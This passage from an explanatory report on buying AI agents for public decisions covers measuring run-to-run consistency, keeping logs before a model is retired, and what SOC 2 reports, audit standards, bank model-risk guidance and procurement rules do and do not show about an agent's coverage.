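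Engineers have since reduced the slowdown. Gond and colleagues let the server generate text quickly, recheck it in blocks of fixed size, and redo it from the first mismatch, so the slowdown falls mainly on requests that need determinism. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) fills empty places in each batch with dummy entries to keep the batch size constant while the model is writing, which was 15% to 324% faster than the usual deterministic method. Xin and colleagues report the smallest slowdown, at 4% to 17% more time per token than on a normal server, while the existing deterministic modes took up to ten times as long. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a developer building determinism into its own software, with an overhead it calls negligible in the step that generates text. The tests used different models and hardware, so a buyer can't rank the methods by these figures, but a vendor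 can no longer assume that determinism doubles the cost of running a model.

Zhao and colleagues limit their guarantee to runs on the same model, hardware, software and arrangement of processors. An integrator that rents a closed model cannot switch the feature on itself, because the developer or a cloud company runs the servers. A ministry that needs identical text would probably have to choose an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, and run it on servers that it or the integrator controls.

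Most decisions don't need identical text from every run, and determinism can hide a weakness. Suppose the choice between full closure and one open lane is almost a tie. A deterministic system will choose the same option every time, so twenty runs will give the ministry twenty identical reports. The ministry would notice the tie only if it also changed things that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of the instruction or the order of the submissions.

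### Measuring agreement

The ministry first has to decide what must match between runs. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports that fewer than 5% of agents' final texts matched word for word in tests, so the ministry might instead require the same recommendation, counts of safety objections within 2% of each other, and mostly the same submissions behind those counts. The last condition matters because totals can agree by accident. If two runs each mark 900 submissions but have only 800 in common, they have marked 1,000 different submissions in total and agree on 80% of them.

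Now suppose the ministry runs the agent twenty times on frozen inputs. Eighteen runs recommend full closure and two recommend keeping one lane open.

- **Share reaching the most common conclusion:** 18 / 20, or 90%. Twenty runs are a small sample, and the 95% interval goes from about 68% to 99%.
- **Pairwise agreement:** Twenty runs form 190 pairs. The eighteen form 153 pairs that agree, and the other two form one more, so agreement is 154 / 190, or 81%. If the ministry picks two of these runs at random, this is the chance that they give the same recommendation.
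- **Success on every one of *k* attempts**, often written pass^k: This measure requires a known right answer. If the engineers have established that full closure is right, the chance that four runs picked at random from the twenty are all correct is (18 × 17 × 16 × 15) / (20 × 19 × 18 × 17), or 63%.

A vendor could also quote pass@4, the chance that at least one of four attempts is right. Here that is 100%, because only two runs are wrong and any four must include a right one. The same twenty runs yield 100%, 90%, 81% or 63%, depending on the formula, so a buyer who receives one percentage should ask for its formula and the number of runs. Even if all twenty runs had agreed, the 95% interval for the share would start at 83%.

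Multiplying the single-try success rate by itself, as in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, gives pass^k only when the attempts are independent, as *ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out. It also fails for averages over several tasks. An agent that always succeeds at one task and always fails at another succeeds on 50% of single tries, and also succeeds four times in a row on 50% of the tasks. An agent with an even chance at both would succeed four times in a row only 6% of the time. The first agent is far more useful if the buyer knows which task it fails, so results should be reported for each task.

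Detecting a small difference between products takes many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, cites a calculation that, on a well-known test of 500 programming tasks, it takes about 9 runs to detect a difference of two percentage points in success rate and about 36 to detect a difference of one point. A vendor who reports a one-point improvement from one run of each version has probably measured noise.

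### How consistent current models and agents are

Google researchers published the most recent large test, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants. Eighteen models each answered every question six times, without tools.

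On single tries, the best five models scored between 96% and 98%. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly in four attempts each, which requires sixteen correct answers. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Small differences between models grew under this rule. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points when all sixteen answers had to be right.

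The scores exaggerate how often models fail at everyday questions, because the standard is sixteen correct answers in a row and the researchers kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong. The pattern of errors is more useful to a buyer. Averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six attempts, so running them again would only have produced more wrong answers. The other half came from questions that a model got right in some attempts and wrong in others, which repetition does reveal.

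Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and reading text in images was among the models' weaker skills, so the ministry should test the 800 scanned letters separately. Consistency depended on how much reasoning the model could do before answering. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35% on the strict measure at its low reasoning setting and 68% at its maximum. An integrator that lowers this setting after the sale to save money could make the product much less consistent without changing the model.

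An agent can go wrong in more ways than a model that answers one question. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 tasks involving web browsing and files and 26 in simulated customer service. Each agent tried each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. Agents often solved a task on some tries but not others, and consistency had improved little over two years of new models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models also did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions, though most still did well when the researchers simulated tool failures.

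Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the fraction of runs in which it succeeds. A success rate of 90% gives 0.64, and 50% gives 0. An agent that always fails gets 1, the best possible score, because its result never changes. The formula measures consistency as intended, but the score would be misleading in a sales brochure that left out the success rate.

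High agreement between runs can even mean that a task is too hard. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) proposes that results vary most on tasks at the edge of an agent's ability, because on much harder tasks every run fails in the same way. Rabanser and colleagues expected a similar pattern, but found instead that consistency usually rose or fell steadily across three levels of difficulty. Whichever pattern holds for consultation responses, the ministry can't take agreement as a sign that the task suits the agent.

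Yagubyan studied where repeated runs of the same task diverge. Six models each made ten attempts at each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same request, so any variation came from the models. Runs mostly used the same tools in the same order, with a similarity of 0.87 out of 1. The details the models entered, such as search terms and dates, matched less well (0.69). When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60% of the time. Vague instructions made the details less consistent (0.52, against 0.72 for clear ones).

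In the half of Yagubyan's conditions where agents chose tools more consistently, 90% of runs were correct, compared with 61% in the other half. Inconsistent tool choice may therefore be a warning sign that is simple to check, although easy tasks probably make agents both consistent and correct. Differences in the details of how agents used the tools had no clear effect on success. That is less reassuring for the ministry, where a different search term can return a different set of submissions. The models tested are also old by now.

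A single successful demonstration is weak evidence. *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery, ran two agents three times on each of 80 problems. A later run succeeded 70% of the time when the agent had solved the problem in its first run, and 6% of the time when it had failed. The random noise in the data also changed between runs, so the agents did not cause all of the variation. Still, a vendor who rehearses ten tasks and shows the buyer only the three that worked would make the agent look more dependable than it is.

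### After the model is withdrawn

All these tests need the model to be available. OpenAI lists each model as active, deprecated (still usable, with an announced end date) or shut down (the standard service refuses requests). According to *When the Model Retires* (2026), trackers put the typical life of a model at 6–12 months, down from 18–24 months. Anthropic retired every Claude 3 model between October 2025 and April 2026, with 60 to 114 days' notice. OpenAI scheduled six models, including GPT-4 and o1, to shut down on the same day in October 2026.

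Researchers have already lost access to models they used. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) counted 8,931 uses of popular models in medical papers. For 42% of those uses, the developer had retired the model by publication or planned to within two years. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes a study that nobody can repeat as specified, because four of its eight model variants disappeared a month after the measurements. A challenge to the bridge decision could easily take more than a month to reach a court.

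What the ministry can still check then depends on what it stored:

| Question | Can anyone still check? | What the ministry must have stored |
|---|---|---|
| Is the count of 900 correct for these labels? | Yes | The classification table and the counting program |
| Do the cited submissions support the report? | Yes | The submissions, and the text the agent received |
| What did the agent do on 9 June? | Yes, by replay | The full trace, including every response from the model, and the integrator's software |
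| Is the recommendation right? | Yes, by re-performance | The submissions and reference data |
| Would a second run have agreed? | Only from earlier tests | The results of the twenty runs |
| Would the answer change without submission 4,417? | Only from earlier tests | Runs with and without that submission |

So the ministry has to test repeatability before the decision, or at the latest before the model's end date. It also needs the exact version name. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) found that only 14% of mentions of major developers' models in papers specified the exact version, and many gave only a product name such as "ChatGPT". Papers also rarely make clear whether a request went directly to the developer or through a cloud company or reseller, even though the route can affect the version and settings.

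Replay works without the model because the software stores the model's responses as well as the tool results. The system described in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) files each response under a hash of the complete request. During a replay, the software makes the same requests in the same order and receives the stored responses. If someone changes the prompt, the hash no longer matches any stored response. *NovaFabric* (2026), which documents a similar recorder, treats sending an old prompt to a hosted model a month later as "a new experiment".

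Having the files from a run may not be enough to replay its decision. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) reports a test in which a language model, acting as auditor, was given the records of 44 runs of a system that develops trading strategies. The model could replay the decision in all 44 cases when the records were ordered by stage and linked to each other, but in none when the same files were in no order.

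The notice period before a model change is the last chance to compare the old and new versions directly, which is one reason to seek contractual notice. The ministry can run each version twenty times on the same frozen inputs. If the old version recommends full closure in 18 runs and the new one in 6, the recommendation depended on the choice of model, and people should look at the question again. The result would not show which version is right. With an open-weight model, the ministry can keep the model itself, but it should also keep the software and a record of the hardware, since both can affect the answer.

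### Human analysts disagree too

If officials asked a consulting firm to write the same report twenty times, the reports would differ, but officials have never done this. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which 29 teams of researchers analysed the same data on whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. A buyer who rejects an agent because 2 runs in 20 disagree may go back to a human process that is less consistent and that nobody has measured.

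The objection is a good one, but testing it requires a comparison that few people have made. The analysts and the agent need the same frozen submissions, the same question and a realistic deadline, and the analysts have to work separately. Rerunning one agent should be compared with giving one analyst the same task again after she has forgotten her first answer, because disagreement between two analysts corresponds to disagreement between two different products.

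Such comparisons easily go wrong. For example, the figures in *Humanity's First Exam* don't show whether people or GPT-6.2 Astra are more consistent. All four human participants were right on 86 of the 136 original questions, or 63%, while the model scored 92.4%. But the human figure combines the answers of four different people who each answered once, while the model's figure is for one system answering four variants four times each. The selection of questions also favoured people, because Kelly and colleagues removed any that fewer than three of the four had solved and kept those that models had failed.

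Bertran and colleagues repeated the football study and two others with AI agents, in 4,946 runs. They used four models and five ways of framing the task, so differences between runs reflect more than a lack of repeatability. A second AI system rejected a third of the runs as unsound. The remaining runs still reached opposing conclusions from the same data, much as the human teams had. Telling an agent that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher when the instructions pressed the agent hardest to find support than when they were most sceptical.

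Even if an agent's runs disagree as often as people do, agreement among twenty runs is weaker evidence than agreement among twenty people, because the runs share one model, one set of prompts and one length limit. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) therefore recommends running any data analysis with models from at least two companies. Runs are also easier to repeat. An official who wants one lane kept open, and whose agent recommends that in 10% of runs, needs ten runs on average to get that recommendation. The official couldn't hire ten consulting firms in an afternoon and conceal nine of their reports. The ministry can guard against this by having the software log every run in storage that the official can't edit, and by printing the number of runs on the report.

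Clearer instructions help both people and agents. When Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the written method of one of the human teams, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's result. The ministry could define "safety objection" and list the criteria for choosing a plan before the first run. If 2 of 20 runs still recommend keeping one lane open, someone should read those two reports before the decision. They may contain a mistake or be the only two that considered a letter from the ambulance service.

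## Audit: what an independent report on a vendor shows

The ministry's own staff can draw samples, plant documents and compare runs, but this takes weeks, and vendors often offer an auditor's report instead. This kind of report, called an assurance report, is an independent practitioner's written opinion on whether a vendor's controls or claims meet stated criteria. It can save the ministry a lot of work, but only on the questions the auditor examined, and someone who reads only the opinion may not learn what those were.

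### How a SOC 2 report works

Software vendors commonly offer a SOC 2 report (short for System and Organization Controls). The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, or AICPA, designed it for companies that handle their customers' data. An independent accounting firm does the tests and signs the opinion. If the ministry's integrator had such a report, it might contain the following:

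| Part | What it contains | The integrator's report |
|---|---|---|
| Management's claims | The vendor's description of its system, with a signed statement that its controls worked | "Only authorised staff can open customers' documents" |
| Criteria | The published list against which the auditor judges the controls | AICPA's criteria for security |
| Scope | The products and suppliers that the auditor looked at | The document platform, without the model developer's servers |
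| Period | The dates the tests cover | 1 January to 31 December 2025 |
| Tests | What the auditor did to check each control | Drew 25 former employees and checked when their accounts closed |
| Exceptions | Tests that failed | 2 of the 25 accounts stayed open for nine days |
| Opinion | The auditor's overall conclusion | The controls met the criteria in all material respects |

A report can contain exceptions and still give a favourable opinion, because the auditor judges whether the failures were serious enough to change the conclusion. If they were, the auditor qualifies the opinion and names the criteria that the vendor did not meet. Vendors often leave their own suppliers out of the audit's scope, so an integrator's report may not cover the company that runs the language model. Most reports also list controls that customers have to operate themselves, such as closing the accounts of their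 own former staff.

arc42's *SOC 2* explains that a Type I SOC 2 report covers the design of controls on a single date, while for a Type II report the auditor tests evidence of their operation from the whole period. Suppose the integrator has a rule that a second engineer must approve every change to the software. For a Type I report, the auditor checks that the rule exists and would work if people followed it. For a Type II report, the auditor might sample 25 changes made during the year and check that a second engineer approved each one. Even a Type II report for 2025 would not cover a language model that the integrator switched to in March 2026.

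The vendor also chooses most of the criteria. Security is the only compulsory category, and the vendor can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. AICPA defines processing integrity as processing that is "complete, valid, accurate, timely, and authorized" to meet the company's objectives, as quoted in *What is Processing Integrity and Who Needs it in their SOC 2?* by the accounting firm Linford & Co. In *SOC 2 Academy*, the audit firm KirkpatrickPrice advises vendors to include this category if their customers rely on the accuracy of the data they process, as buyers of an agent that reads consultation responses do.

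### A clean report on an agent that reads 60%

Suppose the integrator sends the ministry a Type II report that covers only security and lists no exceptions. For twelve months, the integrator's staff encrypted the submissions, limited access to them and closed old accounts on time. During the same period, the agent read only 60% of the ministry's submissions in full. The auditor made no mistake, because the audit covered only security and page nine of the bus company's response disappeared without any intruder being involved.

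If the report included processing integrity, the auditor would come closer to the problem. KirkpatrickPrice's *Processing Integrity Criteria 1.3* lists five things that auditors look for under one of the criteria, including whether the company defines its processing specifications, records what the system does, and processes inputs completely, accurately and on time. A neighbouring criterion, which KirkpatrickPrice also quotes, requires output to be complete and accurate "in accordance with specifications".

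But the integrator writes the specifications. If they define the system as passing the first 6,000 characters of each document to the model, software that discards page nine is working as specified, and the auditor could give a clean opinion on processing integrity too. The same software would fail if the specifications required the system to pass on the whole text or mark the document as incomplete. The ministry should therefore look in the system description for the sentence that defines complete processing. According to AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020), criteria from a body that AICPA has designated are suitable by definition. An accountant may therefore use them, but the ministry still has to decide whether they cover what it needs to know.

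A SOC 2 auditor also tests controls rather than the results they produce. The report may confirm that the integrator's engineers review parsing failures every week but omit the number of failures. Any runs in the auditor's sample may have come from law firms that upload typed documents, which are much easier to parse than handwritten letters.

Accountants can also give an opinion on a figure, for example on the claim that at least 98% of the documents customers loaded in 2025 reached the model in full. Or they can run a list of tests the buyer has written and report the results without an opinion. The ministry would learn more about coverage from either of these than from the standard report, but somebody has to order and pay for it.

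### How financial auditors test a client's own figures

Financial auditors routinely use reports from the client's own software. An auditor confirming what customers owe a company usually starts from the company's list of unpaid invoices. If the software left some invoices off the list, no sample drawn from it will include them.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of companies listed in the United States. Paragraph 10 of *AS 1105*, its standard on audit evidence, covers auditors' use of information produced by the company they are auditing. They must test the information's accuracy and completeness, or test the controls over them. They must also evaluate whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the audit. A single coverage figure for all 12,000 submissions would not be detailed enough if the ministry wants to know about letters.

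Paragraph 10A, a recent addition, covers electronic information that the client received from someone else and passed to the auditor. The auditor must find out where the information came from and how the client handled it, then test either whether the client changed it or the controls over its handling. The requirement applies to audits of financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). The ministry would be in the auditor's position if its integrator forwarded a file described as the model developer's usage record.

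Other parts of AS 1105 also apply to buying AI agents. Evidence that auditors obtain directly is more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly, and original documents are more reliable than scans. Asking the company's staff is never enough by itself to show that a control works, so a vendor's assurances on a sales call aren't enough either. More evidence of the same kind can't make up for poor quality, so a 400-page log is no better than a 40-page one if the same faulty software wrote both.

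The standard is about company accounts and does not bind a ministry that buys software. But with a coverage figure, as with a sales figure, the party that benefits from a high number also runs the system that calculates it.

### Applying the method to a coverage log

The ministry's staff begin with counts that don't depend on the integrator. The web form sent 11,200 confirmation emails, which matches the register. The post room recorded 815 envelopes, but the register lists 800 letters. Staff trace the difference of 15 to nine people who had sent the same letter twice and six letters meant for another department.

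Next they compare the register with the agent's log, which also has 12,000 rows. The totals would be equal even if the log contained 50 submissions twice and lacked 50 others. Matching the identifiers in a spreadsheet takes a few minutes and reveals both errors.

After that they trace individual items in both directions. Under AS 1105, the relevance of a test depends partly on whether the auditor designed it to catch understatement or overstatement. To look for submissions missing from the log, staff draw 60 letters from the boxes in the archive and look up each one, because a test that starts from the log can't find a letter that the log lacks. To look for inflated claims, they draw 60 of the 7,200 rows marked "read in full" and compare the text the model received with the original submission. This second test can also find a row for a letter that never existed, which a test that starts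 from the boxes can't.

Suppose 57 of the 60 rows are correct. In the other three, the respondent had attached a document to the online form, but the software sent the model only the text typed into the box. It recorded "read in full" because it compared what the model received with that typed text. An error rate of three in 60, or 5%, suggests about 360 errors in the 7,200 rows, with a 95% interval from about 75 to 1,000. Now that the staff know the cause, they can count the affected rows instead of estimating. The form's database shows that 410 of the 7,200 submissions had attachments, so the agent read 6,790 in full, or 56.6% of the frame.

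Staff may also want to check the 20 longest responses because those worry them most. AS 1105 allows auditors to pick items this way, but they may not project the results to the rest. If 15 of the 20 are incomplete, the ministry has found a serious fault but still doesn't know how common it is among the other responses.

The model developer's bill is another check on the log. If the submissions read in full average 400 tokens and the truncated ones 1,500, the agent must have sent the model at least 7,200 × 400 + 1,200 × 1,500 tokens, or about 4.7 million. A bill for 2 million tokens would show that the log is wrong, but a bill for 9 million would prove very little, since prompts and repeated requests use tokens too. The ministry should get the bill directly from the developer if it can. If it comes through the integrator, staff need to ask the questions in paragraph 10A.

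### Whether data are good enough for a purpose

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, often relies on databases that other agencies built. Its auditors check whether the data are accurate and complete enough for the report they are writing, rather than certifying the database in general. They read the documentation, interview people who know the system, run electronic tests on the data and trace a sample to source documents. They do more of this work when a finding depends heavily on the data and less when other evidence supports it. They then classify the data as sufficiently reliable for that purpose, not sufficiently reliable, or of undetermined reliability.

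A program can run the electronic tests on every row with little effort, checking for duplicates, empty fields, impossible dates and odd patterns. In the ministry's log, a chart of text lengths would show 1,200 submissions of exactly 6,000 characters. That many respondents would not stop at the same length by chance, so staff would suspect a length limit within minutes, even if the integrator had never mentioned one.

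Whether the log is good enough depends on the claim it is used to support. It is sufficient evidence that the software failed to parse most of the letters, since an error of ten or twenty letters would not change that finding, but it would not support a claim about what share of letter writers object to the closure. If the integrator refuses to hand over the log, the ministry can record the reliability of the coverage figure as undetermined, which is more honest than treating the figure as sound because nobody has found an error in it.

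### How banks check models they cannot open

Banks have bought models from outside companies for decades, for example to score borrowers, and the sellers often keep the workings secret. American regulators issued guidance on how banks should handle this in 2011, and the deposit insurer, the FDIC, adopted it in 2017. Under the FDIC (2024) version, banks should require the vendor to explain the product's components, design and intended use, supply test results, and state the product's limitations and assumptions. Banks also have to validate their own use of the product. Where they can't see the code, they may have to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking.

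Sensitivity analysis means making small changes to the input and observing how the output changes. The ministry can make fourteen copies of a neutral fourteen-page document and insert the same sentence about buses turning across fast traffic on a different page of each. If the agent reports a safety objection only when the sentence is on page one or two, the staff have found the length limit without access to the code.

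Benchmarking compares the model's results with those from another source, such as a rival product or a team of readers. According to the FDIC's text, a close match is evidence in the model's favour, but banks should be careful that it does not give them "a false degree of comfort". For example, two products with the same length limit could produce the same wrong count.

The guidance also asks banks to compare a model's output with actual outcomes, which a ministry can do only for predictions. If the agent forecasts a six-minute delay, for instance, traffic engineers can measure the delay once the bridge is closed. A lender eventually learns which borrowers repaid, but no later event will show the ministry how many submissions contained a safety objection, so it has to pay people to read a sample, as in an elusion test.

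On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still calls the validation of vendor products an important element of risk management. But it describes what "sound practice includes", whereas the 2011 guidance told banks what they should require from the vendor. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank merely for not following it.

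The new guidance also excludes generative AI and agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies planned to ask for information about how banks use them. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to resolve many of their concerns about agents themselves. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that these tools are still subject to the general risk management and governance expectations for banks.

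Part of the gap closed on 4 November 2026, when OCC (2026) issued a framework for its own examiners that mainly concerns generative AI and agents. The framework uses the term "super intelligence" for what regulators used to call artificial intelligence. The law firm Morrison Foerster stresses in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework creates no new requirements for banks. Several of the framework's suggestions would still suit the ministry. A bank may consider the lineage and representativeness of its data, including data that the system creates, such as prompts, outputs and logs. It may also adapt its validation to models that give varying answers or that a vendor updates continuously.

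The OCC suggests stricter controls where failure would do more harm. For example, it says that a simple agent with authority to start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. An agent that only writes reports can still need careful checking. Copilot had no authority to ban anyone from a football match, but its false sentence ended up in a police report. By the OCC's main test, the potential consequence of an error, the ministry's agent would rank fairly high.

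A buyer therefore can't present the 2011 method as a rule that currently binds American banks, especially for agents. The method is still a well-tried way to test a product that its seller won't explain.

### How auditors check television ratings

Advertisers pay for television time according to audience size, which ratings companies estimate from a sample. Advertisers can't tell from a figure of 2.1 million viewers how many households refused to take part. An official who reads that "most respondents" oppose the closure has much the same problem.

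The Media Rating Council, an American industry body, has audited these companies under a common set of standards since the 1960s. Its *Audit and Accreditation Process* describes annual audits by independent accountants, who test how a service selects and recruits its sample and how it collects, edits and processes the data. They also check the service's disclosures, which must include the source of its sample frame, its response rates, errors in its published reports, and how its respondents compare with the population.

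The detailed rules are in the Media Rating Council's *Minimum Standards for Media Rating Research* (2011). Several of them translate directly into evidence that the ministry could ask for:

| What a ratings service must do | Equivalent for the ministry's agent |
|---|---|
| Report how many households it selected and how many supplied usable data | 12,000 submissions received; 7,200 read in full |
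| Describe any part of the target population that its sample frame leaves out | Residents who never responded |
| Draw attention to known omissions and biases that could significantly affect the findings | The software could not parse 480 of the 800 letters |
| Announce significant changes of method in advance and estimate their effect | "The new model finds about 4% more safety objections on the same submissions" |
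| Keep rejected diaries and questionnaires for at least eleven months, marked with the reason | Keep all 3,000 filtered submissions, with the filter's reason for each |
| Record errors in published figures for two years, with their cause, effect and correction | A list of wrong counts in earlier reports |

The last of these rules requires a service to record why it decided not to tell subscribers about an error. A vendor could easily do the same, which would give auditors a record not written by its marketing staff.

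Accreditation applies to a particular service. If a company sells both an accredited and an unaccredited service, the standards require it to give the unaccredited one a different cover and a prominent notice. The Council can also withdraw accreditation from part of a business. In October 2026, it revoked or denied accreditation for nearly two dozen markets in which the ratings company Nielsen measures audiences with its people meters, according to MediaPost's *MRC Revokes, Denies Nearly Two Dozen Nielsen PPM Markets* (2026).

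A buyer of agents who copied this system would have the same weaknesses. Accreditation is voluntary, according to the Council's testimony to Congress (House Oversight Committee, 2012). The full audit reports are confidential to the Council's members, the accountants and the service, so most customers see only the mandatory disclosures. The Council also has not finished its rules on AI. MediaPost's *MRC Issues 'Interim' Guidance On AI In Media Measurement* (2026) describes nine principles from July, with a larger update to follow.

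### Certification to ISO/IEC 42001

A vendor may also show the ministry a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI. It is a management-system standard, so it sets requirements for how an organisation runs its work. The organisation must have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, carry out internal audits and correct the problems it finds. A certification body checks these arrangements, issues a certificate that usually lasts three years, and carries out shorter audits during that period.

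Some of the standard's controls cover event logs and data provenance. The organisation records in a "statement of applicability" which controls it uses and why it left out any others. The ministry learns far more from this document than from the certificate, especially if the integrator has excluded event logs.

Even with every control in place, the certificate would not show that the agent reads long submissions to the end, because the standard sets no minimum for coverage, recall or repeatability. The integrator could identify truncation as a risk, accept it because most customers upload short documents, and record the decision. An auditor could find nothing wrong with that process. The product might also fall outside the certificate's scope, for instance if the certificate covers only a subsidiary that makes chatbots.

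The certificate is still of some use to the ministry, because a certified integrator should have a named person responsible for the system, a written risk assessment and a complaints procedure. If the ministry asks for the risk assessment's entries on long documents and scanned letters, the integrator should be able to find them. If there are none, the ministry knows to test those kinds of document first.

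### Who pays the auditor

The vendor normally chooses and pays the firm that produces its SOC 2 report or certifies it to ISO/IEC 42001. This gives the auditor a reason to keep the client happy, although a firm that signs false opinions risks its licence and reputation. For a buyer, an honest report with a narrow scope is probably the more common danger. For example, an integrator that knows its software truncates documents can keep the problem out of an honest SOC 2 report by excluding processing integrity from the scope.

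Ratings companies also pay for their own audits, and PPC Land's *Media Rating Council* puts the cost for large operations at up to hundreds of thousands of dollars. But they have less control over the audit and its outcome, because the Media Rating Council writes the standards, designates the accounting firm under its rules, and decides on accreditation after seeing the full report.

A single ministry can't impose such terms on a large vendor, but several departments that use the same product could agree on a list of tests and have one accounting firm carry them out. Until then, vendors will want buyers to accept their existing reports as proof of compliance. The ministry can reasonably accept a recent Type II report for the security questions in its tender, because its own staff would struggle to inspect a year of access records. It can draw the sample for coverage itself, because it has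 the submissions, the register and staff to read them.

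## What public buyers already require

The table below shows whether each of ten instruments from five jurisdictions requires vendors to supply three kinds of evidence: coverage figures, lineage records, and proof that a second run agrees with the first. Some of the ten are law or government policy, some bind a vendor only once a buyer puts them into a contract, and the rest are advice.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Coverage | Lineage | Reproducibility |
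|---|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies that use high-impact AI | No figure; agency judges whether the data suit the purpose | No | Tests before use, then monitoring; no repeat runs |
| US memorandum M-25-22 | Federal agencies that buy AI | No | No | Notice of new AI features; no repeat runs |
| US clause 552.239-7001 | Contractors whose contracts contain it | No | Summary of steps and sources, where the system records them | Time to test the next model; buyer may run its own tests |
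| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Providers and users of high-risk systems, from December 2027 | No figure; input data must be representative | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Consistent performance; no repeat runs |
| EU model contractual clauses | Parties that adopt them | As in the AI Act | Logs, and help with explaining single results | As in the AI Act |
| UK AI procurement guidelines | Nobody | Advice to assess data before buying | Advice to avoid "black box" systems | No |
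| UK Crown Commercial Service guidance | Nobody | Up to the buyer | Up to the buyer | Up to the buyer |
| UK algorithmic transparency standard | Central departments and some other public bodies | Describes a tool's data, not a run's | Describes the tool, not a run | Performance figures; no repeat runs |
| Australian model clauses | Parties that adopt them | No | Records of the seller's AI use | No |
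| Singapore's agentic AI framework | Nobody | No | Recommends logging | Recommends repeated tests |

None of the ten instruments requires a vendor to state what share of the relevant material its agent read. This is the most serious gap, because readers can't spot an omission by themselves. The instruments cover lineage better, since several require logs, although they rarely specify what a log must contain. Only Singapore's framework recommends running the same test more than once, and compliance is voluntary.

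### The two federal memoranda

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees US agencies' spending and management, issued two memoranda on AI. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it. Both bind agencies rather than vendors, so a vendor has to meet the memoranda's requirements only if an agency writes them into its contract.

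The strictest duties in M-25-21 concern "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The agency must test such a system before using it, write an impact assessment, monitor the system in operation, train its staff and keep people in charge. The assessment must consider the quality of the data and whether they suit the purpose.

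If the transport ministry were a US agency, an official would first have to decide whether closing a bridge is serious enough to trigger most of the duties. It might be if ambulances had to take a longer route to hospital. But another official could reasonably conclude that the agent only summarises letters, so most of the duties would not apply.

The memorandum allows for vendors that keep their workings secret. An agency without access to the code, model or data must test another way, for example by querying the service and observing the output, or by giving the vendor test data and receiving the results. American bank regulators recommended much the same approach in 2011 for models bought from vendors. The ministry should run the queries itself if it can, because a vendor that receives the sixty planted letters in advance could make sure its agent finds them.

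M-25-22 tells agencies to protect government data, avoid dependence on one vendor and write contracts that allow regular testing and monitoring. Vendors may not train commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's consent. Agencies should also arrange for vendors to notify them before adding new AI features, which would at least alert the ministry that results from earlier repeat runs no longer apply to the product. The memorandum exempts common commercial products with built-in AI, such as word processors. This exemption is large because much of the public sector's AI spending goes on licences for office software.

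Neither memorandum mentions the share of material a system has read or a record linking an answer to its sources. An agency could run every test in M-25-21 on typed documents, get good results, and still buy an agent that misses handwritten letters.

### The traceability requirement of March 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA) went further and drafted a contract clause that would bind vendors directly. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) dates the first draft of clause 552.239-7001 to 6 March 2026. Contracting officers would have had to include it in every GSA contract for AI capabilities.

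The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), contained the strongest lineage requirement in any of the ten instruments. If a system used "reasoning, retrieval, or agentic processes", it had to summarise the steps between input and output. The summary had to be available in the output, in an audit trail and, where applicable, on the user's screen. It had to include at least the following:

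- **Actions:** a summary of the intermediate steps and decision points.
- **Routing:** which model handled the request, and why. Some products send work they judge to be easy to a cheaper model, and the ministry would want to know if the letters went there.
- **Retrieval:** the methods the system used to find data, with "complete source attribution including direct links and relevant excerpts".

Under this wording, the sentence "900 submissions raised a safety objection" would need 900 links, each with the passage that led to that submission's label. An official could open 40 of them and judge whether the passages support the count. The same duty would have helped with Deloitte's report to the Australian department, because anyone checking an excerpt against its source would have found that the cited Crawford books did not exist.

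The strictest wording GSA proposed required attribution only for materials "used in response generation". The bus company's objection on page nine played no part in the agent's answer, so no link would lead to it. The ministry's agent read 7,200 of 12,000 submissions in full, and it could have met that requirement without disclosing anything about the other 4,800.

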